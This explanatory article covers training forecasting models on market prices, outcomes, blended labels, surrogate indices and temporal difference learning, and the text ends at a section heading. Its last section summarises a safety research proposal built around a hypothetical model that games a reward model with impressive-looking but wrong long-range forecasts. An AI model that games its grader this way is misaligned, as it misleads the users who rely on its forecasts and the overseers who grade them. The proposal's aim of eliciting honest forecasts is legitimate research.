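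Levy has since found a flaw in the outcome-based runs that weakens the case against training on outcomes. Those runs used the original version of GRPO, which divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. In a note of October 2026, Levy cites a finding by Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec that omitting this division improves calibration (how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies), and regrets not omitting it.

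Suppose that an event has a probability of 0.9 and that all the model's forecasts are close to 0.9. Under squared error, when the event happens, the reward rises by 0.2 for each unit that the forecast moves up. When it does not happen, the reward rises by 1.8 for each unit that the forecast moves down. These effects cancel on average, because 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.1 × 1.8. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes the two effects the same size, so the forecast drifts towards 1, the more frequent outcome. The method then behaves like absolute error, which rewards a model for claiming more certainty than it has. A market price avoids this problem because it gives each question a single target between 0 and 1, and the division does not change which forecast is closest to that target.

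The flaw therefore put outcomes at a disadvantage compared with prices. It could explain why random labels did worse than no labels in the simulation, since it would push an answer of 60 towards 100. It is harder to see how the flaw would make the models trained on real outcomes settle on 50%, which Levy attributes to noise.

### Training on resolved events

Two other projects left out the division and trained successfully on outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used one language model to write 5,120 yes-or-no questions from news articles and another to look up what happened. They then trained Qwen3-32B with the logarithmic score, showing the model only articles from before each forecast date. All the test questions came from a later period than the training questions.

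On 293 human-written Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. The untrained model was hardly better than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which is seven times larger and scored 0.211. Training reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, from 0.218 to 0.104. These results use real outcomes, so they are better evidence of forecasting skill than agreement with prices.

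Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, reduced the noise by training on open-ended questions instead of yes-or-no ones. On a yes-or-no question, a model can reason badly and still be right about half the time, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning. A lucky guess is much less likely on an open-ended question, such as who will become Ukraine's next prime minister. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into the 52,183 questions in their OpenForesight dataset.

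Chandak and colleagues trained a model to name an answer and give the probability that it is right. They first rewarded it with a version of the Brier score that gives 0 to an answer with a stated probability of zero. Under this rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, even when the model states 10%. The model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. They then added one point for a correct answer, which raised the average reward for the same guess to 0.11. The extra point does not depend on the stated probability, so for any given answer, stating the true probability still earns the highest average reward. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved.

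The final model, OpenForecaster8B, had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B on 302 later questions and named the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B. In a separate test with a Llama model, Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy and Brier score kept improving as they added training questions. But training made the model worse when they left in questions that revealed their own answers.

The results of the three projects fit the calculation above. Levy had 512 markets and found that prices worked better, while the two projects that succeeded with outcomes used ten and a hundred times as many questions. But the projects also differed in their models, questions and training methods, and none trained the same model on both labels for the same questions. They do show that a model can learn from noisy outcomes when it has thousands of them. Outcomes are also available for events that nobody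 trades on, including most events in the news.

### Blending prices with outcomes

A model trained on market prices also learns the traders' errors. If traders generally overprice unlikely events, the model will learn to overestimate the probability of those events, and training on more markets of the same kind will not correct the bias. Lee and colleagues warn that training a model only on market forecasts will make it hard for the model to surpass them.

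This objection is strongest for errors that many markets share. Suppose a rumour makes traders overprice one merger, and a different rumour makes them underprice a similar one. A model trained without data on either rumour will learn something close to the average of the two prices, which may be more accurate than either. The model can therefore be more accurate than some of the prices it was trained on, but it will still learn any error common to all of them.

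Using outcomes as part of the label also reduces the shared error. Lee and colleagues describe several ways to do this. In one, by Danny Halawi and colleagues, a forecast counts as correct if it lies within 15 percentage points of the market price, on the side of the actual outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% would count. A developer could also reward the model for predicting outcomes but penalise forecasts far from the price, less so in markets with few traders. Or the developer could give the model the price as an input and use the outcome as the label.

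The simplest blend is a weighted average of the price and the outcome. Let A be the mean squared error from outcomes, p(1 − p)/n, and let B be the error from the proxy, c² + v/n. If the noise in the proxy is unrelated to the outcomes, a label that gives the proxy a weight of w has an error of

(1 − w)²A + w²B

This is smallest when w = A/(A + B). For the example with p = 0.3, c = 0.05 and v = 0.01, the typical errors in percentage points are:

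| Comparable events | Outcomes only | Proxy only | Best weight on the proxy | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 5.9 | 86% | 5.5 |
| 80 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 50% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 8% | 1.4 |

Blending the two labels helps most when they are about equally good. With very few or very many events, it is little better than using the better label alone.

Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, tested a blend of this kind on company takeovers. After a company announces a takeover, the target's share price reflects how likely investors think the deal is to close. If the offer is $50 a share, the shares trade at $46, and they would be worth $30 without the offer, the implied probability of closing is (46 − 30)/(50 − 30) = 0.8. The $30 is an estimate, and an error in it biases the proxy. If the true figure were $36, the implied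 probability would be 0.71.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict, among other things, whether a deal would collapse without a higher bid. For this outcome, the label was

α(1 − m) + (1 − α)F

where m is the implied probability of a good outcome seven days after the forecast date, and F is 1 if the deal collapsed without a higher bid and 0 if it did not. They took m from a week later to give investors time to digest the news. A price from further in the future would have absorbed more of what happened.

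The weight α starts at 0.3 when the company announces the deal and falls to zero as the deal nears resolution. With m = 0.8, the first label would be 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76 for a deal that later collapsed and 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.06 for one that did not. A declining weight makes sense because a deal's result is usually less uncertain near the end, so the outcome is a less noisy label.

Jajal and colleagues trained the model on 1,244 deals and tested its forecasts on 404 later ones. Because about 84% of deals close, they used a version of the Brier score that gives good and bad outcomes equal weight. The model scored 0.151 with the blended labels and 0.181 with outcomes alone, and its calibration error was 0.039 with the blend and 0.081 without it (lower is better for both measures). This comparison is the most direct evidence that adding prices to the label helps, since the rest of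 the system stayed the same.

The model also beat the market, whose implied probabilities scored 0.199 even after the researchers had recalibrated them on past deals. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.36 with the implied probabilities, compared with 0.75 for a conventional statistical model that used them as an input. Training the model partly on prices therefore did not make its forecasts closely follow the market's. But the price never made up more than 30% of the label, and GPT-4o's forecasts already had a correlation of 0.30 with the market before fine-tuning. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model trained on prices alone would behave.

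### Correcting a proxy with a small trusted sample

In the calculation above, even the best-weighted blend has at least half the squared error of the better label. Bastani (2018), in *Predicting with Proxies*, proves a similar limit for linear models with many features. She considers a developer with plentiful proxy data and a few cases with the true outcome, which she calls gold data. The developer might train a model on each and average them, or train one model on all the data with extra weight on the gold cases. Either way, the error can fall by at most a constant factor compared with the better of the models trained on proxy or gold data alone.

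A developer can do better by using the trusted cases to learn how the proxy is wrong. In a simple example from the takeover study, the researchers recalibrated the market's implied probabilities by fitting a curve with two adjustable numbers to past deals, which improved the market's score from 0.229 to 0.199. Two numbers are enough if the market is wrong in the same way about every deal, but the bias often depends on the features of the case.

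Bastani's main example is hotel recommendations on the travel site Expedia, which wants to predict purchases, which are rare, but has far more data on clicks. She found that clicks and purchases follow nearly the same pattern, except that a high price puts people off buying a hotel room much more than it puts them off clicking on it. A model trained on clicks would therefore recommend hotels that are too expensive.

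Her method has two steps. The developer first fits a linear model to the proxy data, which gives a coefficient bⱼ for each feature j. The second step uses only the trusted data and finds new coefficients βⱼ that minimise

average squared error + λ Σ |βⱼ − bⱼ|

The second term penalizes departures from the proxy model. Because this penalty, a form of the LASSO, adds up absolute differences, it tends to leave most coefficients exactly at their proxy-model values and change only those for which the trusted data give strong evidence. A very large λ gives the proxy model, and a λ of zero gives a model fitted to the trusted data alone.

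Suppose the Expedia model has 100 features and only the coefficient for price is wrong. A few hundred purchases may be too few to estimate 100 coefficients but could be enough to show that the effect of price is several times stronger than estimated from clicks. The method keeps the other 99 coefficients from the click data.

The two-step method assumes that the bias is sparse, affecting only a small number s of the d features. With enough proxy data, the number of trusted cases it needs for a given accuracy grows roughly with s² and only slowly with d. The number grows with d² for a model of the trusted data alone, an average of models or a weighted fit, so doubling the number of features would quadruple the trusted data these methods need.

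Bastani also tested the method on diabetes risk, where a small hospital borrows a model from a larger one. Most features had similar effects at both hospitals, but staff differed in how often they recorded certain conditions, such as obesity, in patients with similar body weights. The method predicted better than the alternatives in both the hotel and hospital tests. It also shows the developer which coefficients had to change, and so where the proxy is biased.

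The advantage disappears if the bias is spread over most of the features. For example, people who click and people who buy might differ a little in how they respond to every feature, and the second step would then have to use the trusted data to correct every coefficient. Too little proxy data causes a similar problem, because random errors from the first step look like small biases in all the coefficients. If the proxy is nearly unbiased, the second step has little to correct.

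The method also cannot correct a bias caused by something missing from the data. If attractive photographs draw clicks and the data do not describe the photographs, no change to the other coefficients will fully remove the error. The trusted cases cannot correct the effect of a feature that hardly varies among them, either. If a site checks purchases only for cheap hotels, it cannot estimate how strongly high prices deter buyers, so the trusted sample should include expensive hotels too.

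## Predicting outcomes that arrive too late to train on

Some outcomes, such as mortgage defaults, are reliable but arrive years after a developer needs them. The developer can instead use a surrogate, a proxy measured early that stands in for the later outcome. For defaults, a lender could use whether the borrower missed a payment in the first six months. Suppose that among its old loans, 30% of borrowers who missed a payment in that period later defaulted, compared with 2% of the others. After six months, the lender can label each new loan 0.30 if the borrower has missed a payment and 0.02 otherwise, then train on these labels.

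Most of the theory of surrogates comes from medicine and economics, where researchers want to know whether a treatment works before the final results are in. This is harder than predicting who will do well, because a treatment can improve the surrogate without improving the outcome. A developer who trains a model to choose actions faces the same difficulty.

### Prentice's condition

In the 1980s, medical researchers often accepted a surrogate if it correlated well with the outcome they cared about. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter rule. If a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, it should have no effect on the true outcome, so that testing for an effect on the surrogate is a valid way to test for an effect on the true outcome.

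This works if the surrogate accounts for everything the treatment does to the outcome. Let W be the treatment, S the surrogate or surrogates, X the background variables and Y the late outcome. The condition is

Y ⊥ W | S, X

which means that Y is independent of W among people with the same S and X. For someone who knows a patient's surrogate and background, the treatment gives no further information about the late outcome. In terms of averages,

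E[Y | S, X, W = 1] = E[Y | S, X, W = 0]

Prentice stated the condition in terms of death rates. At any time in the trial, patients with the same surrogate history must have the same death rate regardless of treatment. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, because otherwise a change in the surrogate would not be evidence of a change in the outcome.

One of Prentice's examples shows how demanding this is. Trials of breast cancer screening take many years to show an effect on deaths, so researchers considered using diagnoses of advanced cancer as a surrogate. Screened and unscreened women with such a diagnosis would need to have the same risk of death, and so would screened and unscreened women without one. This requirement can fail if "advanced" is defined too narrowly, because screening can then prevent deaths from cancers that the definition leaves out. It can also fail if the definition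 is too broad, since the screened women's "advanced" cancers may be milder than the other women's.

Whether a surrogate works also depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs, so a developer cannot assume that a surrogate from one setting will work in another.

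### Building a surrogate index

A treatment often works in several ways, and a single early measurement may reflect only one of them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements, called surrogates, into one prediction of the late outcome. Their method uses data from an experiment, which has the treatment and the surrogates but not the late outcome, and older records, which have the surrogates and the late outcome but not the treatment.

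The researcher first uses the old records to estimate the average late outcome for each combination of surrogates and background variables:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This function, μ, is the surrogate index. The researcher then uses it to predict the late outcome for each person in the experiment. If the experiment assigned treatment at random, the estimated effect is the average prediction in the treated group minus the average in the control group.

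Suppose a school district tests smaller classes and wants to know the effect on graduation. In old records, each extra point in mathematics is associated with a graduation rate 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 0.2 percentage points higher. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the index predicts a rise of 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 percentage points in the graduation rate.

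The index can be more precise than the late outcome. Whether a pupil graduates depends on many things unrelated to class size, and most of them happen after the tests. The index leaves out this later variation, so its average is less noisy.

### Three assumptions

The treatment in the experiment must be unconfounded, meaning that people with the same background variables were equally likely to receive it regardless of their prospects. Random assignment guarantees this. If ambitious people had chosen to join a training programme, their early success would partly reflect their ambition, and the programme's effect as estimated with the index would include the effect of that ambition.

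Surrogacy, the second assumption, is Prentice's condition. It fails when the treatment affects the outcome by a route that the surrogates miss. For example, smaller classes may raise later earnings by improving social skills that tests do not measure. Adding more surrogates can help. Athey and colleagues describe an online shop whose records come from informative advertisements, so many people who click go on to buy. A clickbait advertisement would get many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based on clicks alone would predict too many sales. An index that also used time spent on the site would overpredict by less.

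Surrogacy can fail even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden common cause of the surrogate and the outcome is enough to make it fail. Suppose that 40 of every 100 unemployed people are highly motivated. Without training, these 40 find jobs within a year and still have jobs five years later, while the other 60 have no job at either time. A training programme then helps 20 of the 60 into early jobs that do not last. In records from before the programme, everyone with an early job also had a late one, but only because motivation caused both. The surrogate index therefore predicts 60 late jobs with the programme and 40 without, when the true number is 40 either way.

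The third assumption, comparability, is that the surrogates and the outcome are related in the same way in the old records and in the experiment. A World Bank blog post gives the example of testing job training in Guatemala and using Mexican social security records to estimate how early employment predicts later employment. The old records must also include people like those in the experiment. If nobody in the records scored above 90 on a test, researchers cannot use them to learn what a score of 95 predicts.

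With a single surrogate and linear relationships, a short formula shows how these failures affect the estimate. Let a be the treatment's effect on the surrogate, b the surrogate's true effect on the outcome, and d the treatment's direct effect on the outcome. Let b₀ be the slope in the old records. Then

true effect = ba + d

index estimate = b₀a

A hidden common cause or a change in conditions makes b₀ differ from b. The resulting error is proportional to a, so it is small if the treatment barely moves the surrogate. The error from a direct effect is d, regardless of how much the surrogate moves.

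Neither dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome, so researchers cannot use the data to test whether surrogacy and comparability hold. They have to argue for these assumptions from knowledge of the field, or wait for some late outcomes.

### A job-training programme

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a case where the late outcomes were already known. In the late 1980s, California ran a randomised trial of Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside county, 4,405 people were in the treatment group and 1,040 in the control group. Over the following 36 quarters, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

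The researchers tried to predict this figure without using Riverside's late outcomes. They used old records from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and ignored whether each person had been treated. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters.

The table shows the results in percentage points. The second column is the programme's average effect on employment during the early quarters alone. The last column uses Riverside's late outcomes to test surrogacy. It gives the remaining difference in late employment between treated and untreated people with the same surrogates and background, which should be zero if surrogacy holds.

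| Quarters of data | Early effect on employment | Surrogate index | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | −0.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index's estimate was within 0.3 points of the true effect, and it was available seven and a half years before the trial's last results. Its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. The early effect on employment was nearly twice the long-term one, because the programme's benefits faded. For quarterly earnings, the index's estimate was $239 and the true effect was $249.

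With only one or two quarters, the index was far too low. The last two columns add up to between 6.1 and 6.7 in every row, close to the true effect. The index therefore missed almost exactly the part of the effect that the surrogates did not yet reflect.

Comparability held less well. With six quarters of data, people in Riverside had late employment 1.1 points lower than similar people elsewhere, a difference too large to be chance. The estimate was still close, but dropping either assumption would have left a wide range of possible effects: −18.6 to 12.4 points without surrogacy, and −7.6 to 19.4 points without comparability.

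Athey and colleagues also knew the long-term result when they judged that six quarters were enough. Someone evaluating a new programme would not know whether to stop at two quarters or six. Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a public library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in past studies, so that later studies of similar programmes can use them.

Early measurements can also be too noisy to reveal the full effect. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, consider a treatment that works through something nobody observes, such as customer satisfaction, which affects clicks, visits and other behaviour. If k measurements have independent errors of equal size, an ordinary regression index finds only a fraction

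k / (k + r)

of the true effect, where r is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the hidden quantity. With r = 1, one measurement gives half of the effect, four give 80% and nine give 90%. Extra measurements help less if they share the same errors.

### The surrogate paradox

An index that is too low may lead a company to drop a good idea, but an index with the wrong sign is worse. Suppose each unit of a surrogate raises the late outcome by 2 units, and a treatment raises the surrogate by 0.3. The index predicts a gain of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the treatment also directly lowers the outcome by 1 unit, the true effect is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the outcome, yet makes the outcome worse.

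The best-known case comes from heart medicine. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra beats. Some drugs suppress these beats, and doctors hoped they would also prevent deaths. To test this, researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first gave 2,309 patients one of three drugs, which suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone who took part.

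The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) compared patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, with patients on placebo after an average follow-up of ten months. Of the 730 patients on the drugs, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heartbeat and non-fatal cardiac arrests, but there were 33 of these events in the drug group and 9 in the placebo group. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

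Extra heartbeats predict death in people who take no drug. More data on untreated patients would have made the estimate of that relationship more precise, but no amount could have shown that the drugs were dangerous.

The trial's result is also limited to the patients it enrolled, who had recently had a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the result to many other heart conditions without direct evidence.

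The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggested three questions for judging the risk of a paradox, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises. Could the treatment cause harm without acting through the surrogate, as in CAST? Could a hidden common cause explain the link between surrogate and outcome, as motivation did in the employment example? Could the people in whom the treatment changes the surrogate differ from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome?

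To see how that last problem arises, suppose a website has 80 casual users and 20 subscribers. A redesign leads each casual user to make one more visit a week, which does not affect revenue, and each subscriber to make two fewer, each of which reduces revenue by a dollar. Average visits rise by (80 − 40)/100 = 0.4 per user, but average revenue falls by 40 cents. This happens even though the redesign affects revenue only through visits and no hidden cause is involved.

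### How often effects reverse online

Technology companies run thousands of experiments a year and can check how often short-term results mislead them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 200 experiments on Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with a total of 1,098 test versions. For each version, they used 14 days of data to predict its effect on a measure averaged over 63 days. They used daily values of the same measure as the surrogates, and call this an auto-surrogate.

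The 14-day index and the 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the versions Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant benefit at 63 days, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. The index identified 65% of all the versions that had a significant benefit at 63 days.

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because about 79% of the 63-day measurements showed no significant effect, so a rule that always predicted no effect would have agreed 79% of the time. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average, and 63 days may be too short for some harms to appear. The absence of harmful launches is stronger evidence, since the surrogate paradox would lead to harmful launches.

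Zhang and colleagues argue that running experiments faster can make up for the missed benefits. If the index finds 65% of the good versions, Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to find as many, and it could run up to four times as many if each took two weeks instead of two months. This assumes that extra experiments cost little and that the additional ideas are as good as the current ones.

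*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. They also found it hard to improve on a metric's short-run value as a predictor of its long-run value. To predict how a change will affect daily users in six months, for example, a company could start with the change's effect on daily users in the first week.

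The experts mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the right decision, so this need not conflict with the job-training study, in which the early effect was nearly double the long-term one. An estimate of 11.7 points instead of 6.4 still correctly shows that the programme raises employment, though it could mislead someone comparing the programme's benefits with its cost. Effect sizes often change over time in online experiments too. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. In an experiment at Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the number of advertisements more than doubled between two months and one year.

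The experts also identified cases where the sign does reverse. Changes to content quality are the clearest group:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking for a random group of users | After one month, about 0.4% more posts seen | After two years, less activity overall |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, 0.5% less watch time | After three months, more watch time |
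| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | After a year, more time spent |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | More effort spent refining searches | Fewer return visits |

In the Facebook ranking experiment, most of the effect came from removing the checks against clickbait and pages full of advertisements. Sigerson and colleagues took the YouTube case and the two-year Facebook result from an earlier industry workshop, written up in the preprint *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). Outside content quality, they list games that charge players so aggressively that many leave, and some pricing experiments.

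A short-run metric can also be a poor surrogate even when it does not move in the opposite direction from the long-run outcome. Few people book a trip during any given week, so a travel site needs other signs of interest. A company that measures monthly users has no equivalent measure after seven days. Past experience is a weak guide for a new product or a radical redesign.

Experiments that run for a year are not typical, because companies usually stop an experiment early if the results look very good or very bad. This weakens the evidence that reversals are rare, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Even so, a company testing an ordinary change has reasonable grounds to rely on early results, especially if it runs a few long experiments to check them.

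### Allowing for hidden common causes

The experts trusted indices learned from ordinary records less than those learned from past experiments. People with plenty of free time use a platform heavily both this week and next year, so an index learned from ordinary records overstates how much a change in this week's use would affect next year's. In the Pandora experiment, several methods based on such records gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign. However, few companies have enough long experiments to learn an index from those alone.

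Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, offer a way to correct for a hidden common cause without more experiments, but it needs two indirect measurements of that cause. In a job-training study, the hidden cause might be ability or motivation, and the measurements could be a test taken before the programme and a survey afterwards of people's confidence in finding work. The method uses both measurements to separate the effect of early employment from the effect of the hidden cause.

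When Hung and Chen applied the method to Job Corps, another training programme, its estimates closely matched the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased. The researcher must still find measurements that reflect the hidden cause but do not affect the outcome. The method also assumes that the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome, so it would not have prevented the mistake in CAST.

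### Using the index as a training label

A developer who only wants to predict the late outcome needs much weaker assumptions. Suppose that a model uses features X, and that each new case has the surrogate index as its label. The average label among cases with the same features is

E[ E[Y | S, X] | X ] = E[Y | X]

which is the average late outcome that the model should predict. This is a general rule of probability and does not require Prentice's condition. The developer does need comparability, so that the relationship in the old records still holds for the new cases.

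Suppose 10% of borrowers with certain features miss an early payment. The lender labels their loans 0.30 and the others 0.02, so the average label is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.048. If the old relationship between early missed payments and default still holds for these borrowers, 4.8% of them will default. The labels have a variance of 0.007, compared with 0.046 for the outcomes, so it takes about six recorded outcomes to estimate the average as precisely as one label does. The lender can therefore train its model with fewer loans, as well as years earlier.

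For this to work, the model trained on the old records has to include every feature that the new model relies on. A missed payment might be a much worse sign for salaried borrowers than for self-employed ones, whose income arrives irregularly. If the lender gives both groups the same label for a missed payment, the new model will learn the wrong risk for each.

Hidden common causes of a proxy and an outcome don't make predictions worse as long as their effects stay the same. For example, free time helps explain who will still use a platform next year, so a model that detects it through early activity will predict better. Problems arise when someone uses the predictions to decide how to increase activity. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* makes the same distinction for cancer trials, where a surrogate can predict which patients will survive even when a treatment's effect on the surrogate does not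 predict its effect on survival.

If the model chooses actions, Prentice's condition has to hold for every action it might choose. Suppose the lender lets the model offer some borrowers a six-month payment holiday. Nobody can miss a payment during the holiday, so every borrower who gets one receives the label 0.02. A model trained on these labels would learn to offer holidays to everyone, whether or not the holidays prevent defaults.

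The finding that reversals are rare also carries over less well to training a policy, because it concerns changes that engineers thought worth testing. A ranking system trained on early engagement chooses from far more options and favours those that score highest, which may well include clickbait. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar danger in targeting a surrogate directly. A company might learn from past experiments that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then send every user a notification on day 7. Activity that day would go up, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it had before.

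An index that is right on average can still bias both predictors and policies trained on it. If it is too high for new users and too low for long-time users, a policy trained to decide whom to target will favor new users too much.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) provides the most direct test of the surrogate index as a training label. It compared policies trained on early revenue, on a surrogate index and on actual revenue over 18 months. Early revenue was a poor training label here, even though short-run metrics are hard to beat for judging ordinary experiments. Policies trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. Policies trained on the index gave results similar to those trained on actual 18-month revenue, though Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison had too little statistical power to rule out a real difference.

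As late outcomes arrive, the developer can use them to correct the labels. In *Predictions as Surrogates*, Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026) study a related problem, in which an AI model's predictions stand in for expensive measurements. They use the cases with true outcomes to learn how the true outcome depends on the prediction and the other variables, then adjust the predictions accordingly. In large samples, the resulting estimates are at least as precise as those from the true outcomes alone, even if the adjustment is imperfect.

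That guarantee covers estimates of quantities such as averages and regression coefficients, and it assumes that the cases with true outcomes resemble the rest. When outcomes are delayed, those cases are usually the oldest. A lender that corrects its labels with ten-year-old loans is assuming that those loans resemble recent ones. If lending has changed since then, the correction may make the new model reflect the old conditions.

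## Training on later forecasts and hindsight judgements

Building a surrogate index requires old records that include the late outcome. No such records exist for an election unlike earlier ones, or for how people fare after taking a new chatbot's advice. In these cases, a developer can still train on a signal that uses information that arrived after the model answered. A later forecast of the same event can serve as the label for an earlier one, and people can judge a piece of advice after seeing what it led to.

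### Temporal difference learning

Suppose that in August a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning in November, and that in September, after a month of new polls, it gives 60%. Nobody knows the result yet, but the September forecast reflects some of what has happened since August, so a developer can use it to correct the August forecast. Researchers call this temporal difference (TD) learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, credits it to a 1988 paper by Richard Sutton. The update rule is

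V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, and V(s) is the model's estimate of the total reward still to come. The reward received between the two situations is r, the discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. A forecaster receives no reward before the election and has no reason to discount the result, so r = 0 and γ = 1. With α = 0.1, the August estimate moves from 0.50 to 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.51. The model will then give slightly higher forecasts in similar situations.

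The alternative, which researchers call the Monte Carlo method, is to wait for the actual outcome and use it as the label. Outcomes are noisier than later forecasts because they also reflect everything that happens after those forecasts are made. Suppose a candidate's true chance of winning an election is 0.5 in August and will move to 0.4 or 0.6 by September, with equal probability. Accurate September forecasts then average 0.5 with a variance of 0.01, while the election results have a variance of 0.25, so one September forecast estimates the August chance as precisely as the average of 25 results.

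That calculation assumes that the September forecasts are accurate, but they come from a model that is still learning. If they are too high, the August forecasts will become too high as well. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes TD estimates as biased but often less variable than Monte Carlo ones, the same tradeoff as with market prices. With TD learning, though, the bias can shrink during training, because outcomes correct the last forecasts, which then correct the earlier ones. For models that store a separate estimate for each situation, TD learning converges on the right values under suitable conditions.

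*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) proves that, in the setting it studies, the Monte Carlo method is never more accurate than temporal difference (TD) learning at estimating future reward once there are enough data. TD helps most when comparing two situations that soon lead to the same later situation. If two campaign plans usually leave a candidate in the same position by September, TD can compare them on what happens before September, while the Monte Carlo comparison also includes the noise from September to the election.

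A developer can also blend the two methods using a version called TD(λ). Setting λ = 0 gives the rule above, and values near 1 give something close to the Monte Carlo method.

Researchers have begun to use repeated forecasts with language models too. In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), an agent researches the same open question several times. A later attempt can reveal a factor the agent missed earlier or a conclusion it reached too confidently, and the agent can use what it learned on its next attempt, before anyone knows the answer. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) also has agents forecast the same event on a series of dates, but it scores every forecast against the actual outcome.

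### Recursive forecasting

Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, proposes a different way to use later forecasts. It addresses models that could make good long-range forecasts but have no incentive to do so.

The post imagines a model in 2032, called Requiem, that makes excellent forecasts up to a month ahead. When users ask in August about the November election, its reasoning is unusually polished but turns out to be wrong. In training, developers could check only the forecasts that resolved within about a month. A reward model graded the longer-range ones immediately, so Requiem learned to make them look impressive. Arun's method is meant for the case where Requiem is a "myopic fitness-seeker", a model that mainly pursues reward, influence or similar short-term success.

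Recursive forecasting breaks the long forecast into steps short enough to reward:

| Date | What the developer asks | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | What will you predict in September that you will forecast in October? | The September answer |
| September 7 | What will you forecast in October? | The October answer |
| October 7 | Who will win? | The election result in November |

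Suppose a model gives a candidate a 55% chance of winning in August, 60% in September and 70% in October, and the candidate wins. If each forecast is scored against the next one, and the last against the result, the squared-error penalties are 0.0025 for August, 0.01 for September and 0.09 for October. The model receives each reward within about a month.

To see why this should produce honest forecasts, it helps to work backwards. In October, the model does best by giving its true probability, because the election decides the reward. In September, the best answer under squared error is the average of the forecasts it might give in October. If those will be accurate, their average is

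E[ P(win | October) | September ] = P(win | September)

which is the probability of a win given what the model knows in September. The same reasoning applies in August. The model might expect to make a mistake in October and be tempted to predict the mistake. Arun's answer is that the October model also has an incentive to avoid it, and will do so if it is equally able to spot it.

The chain has to end in a real outcome. If it stopped in October, the model could answer 99% every month and get a perfect score, whatever happened in the election.

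In the notation of TD learning, the August forecast is V(s) and the September forecast is V(s′). But TD learning trains a model to forecast better, while recursive forecasting is mainly meant to get a capable model to report what it already knows. Arun hopes it will work fairly well even before any training, as long as developers explain the rewards to the model. The post reports no experiments.

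### How errors travel along the chain

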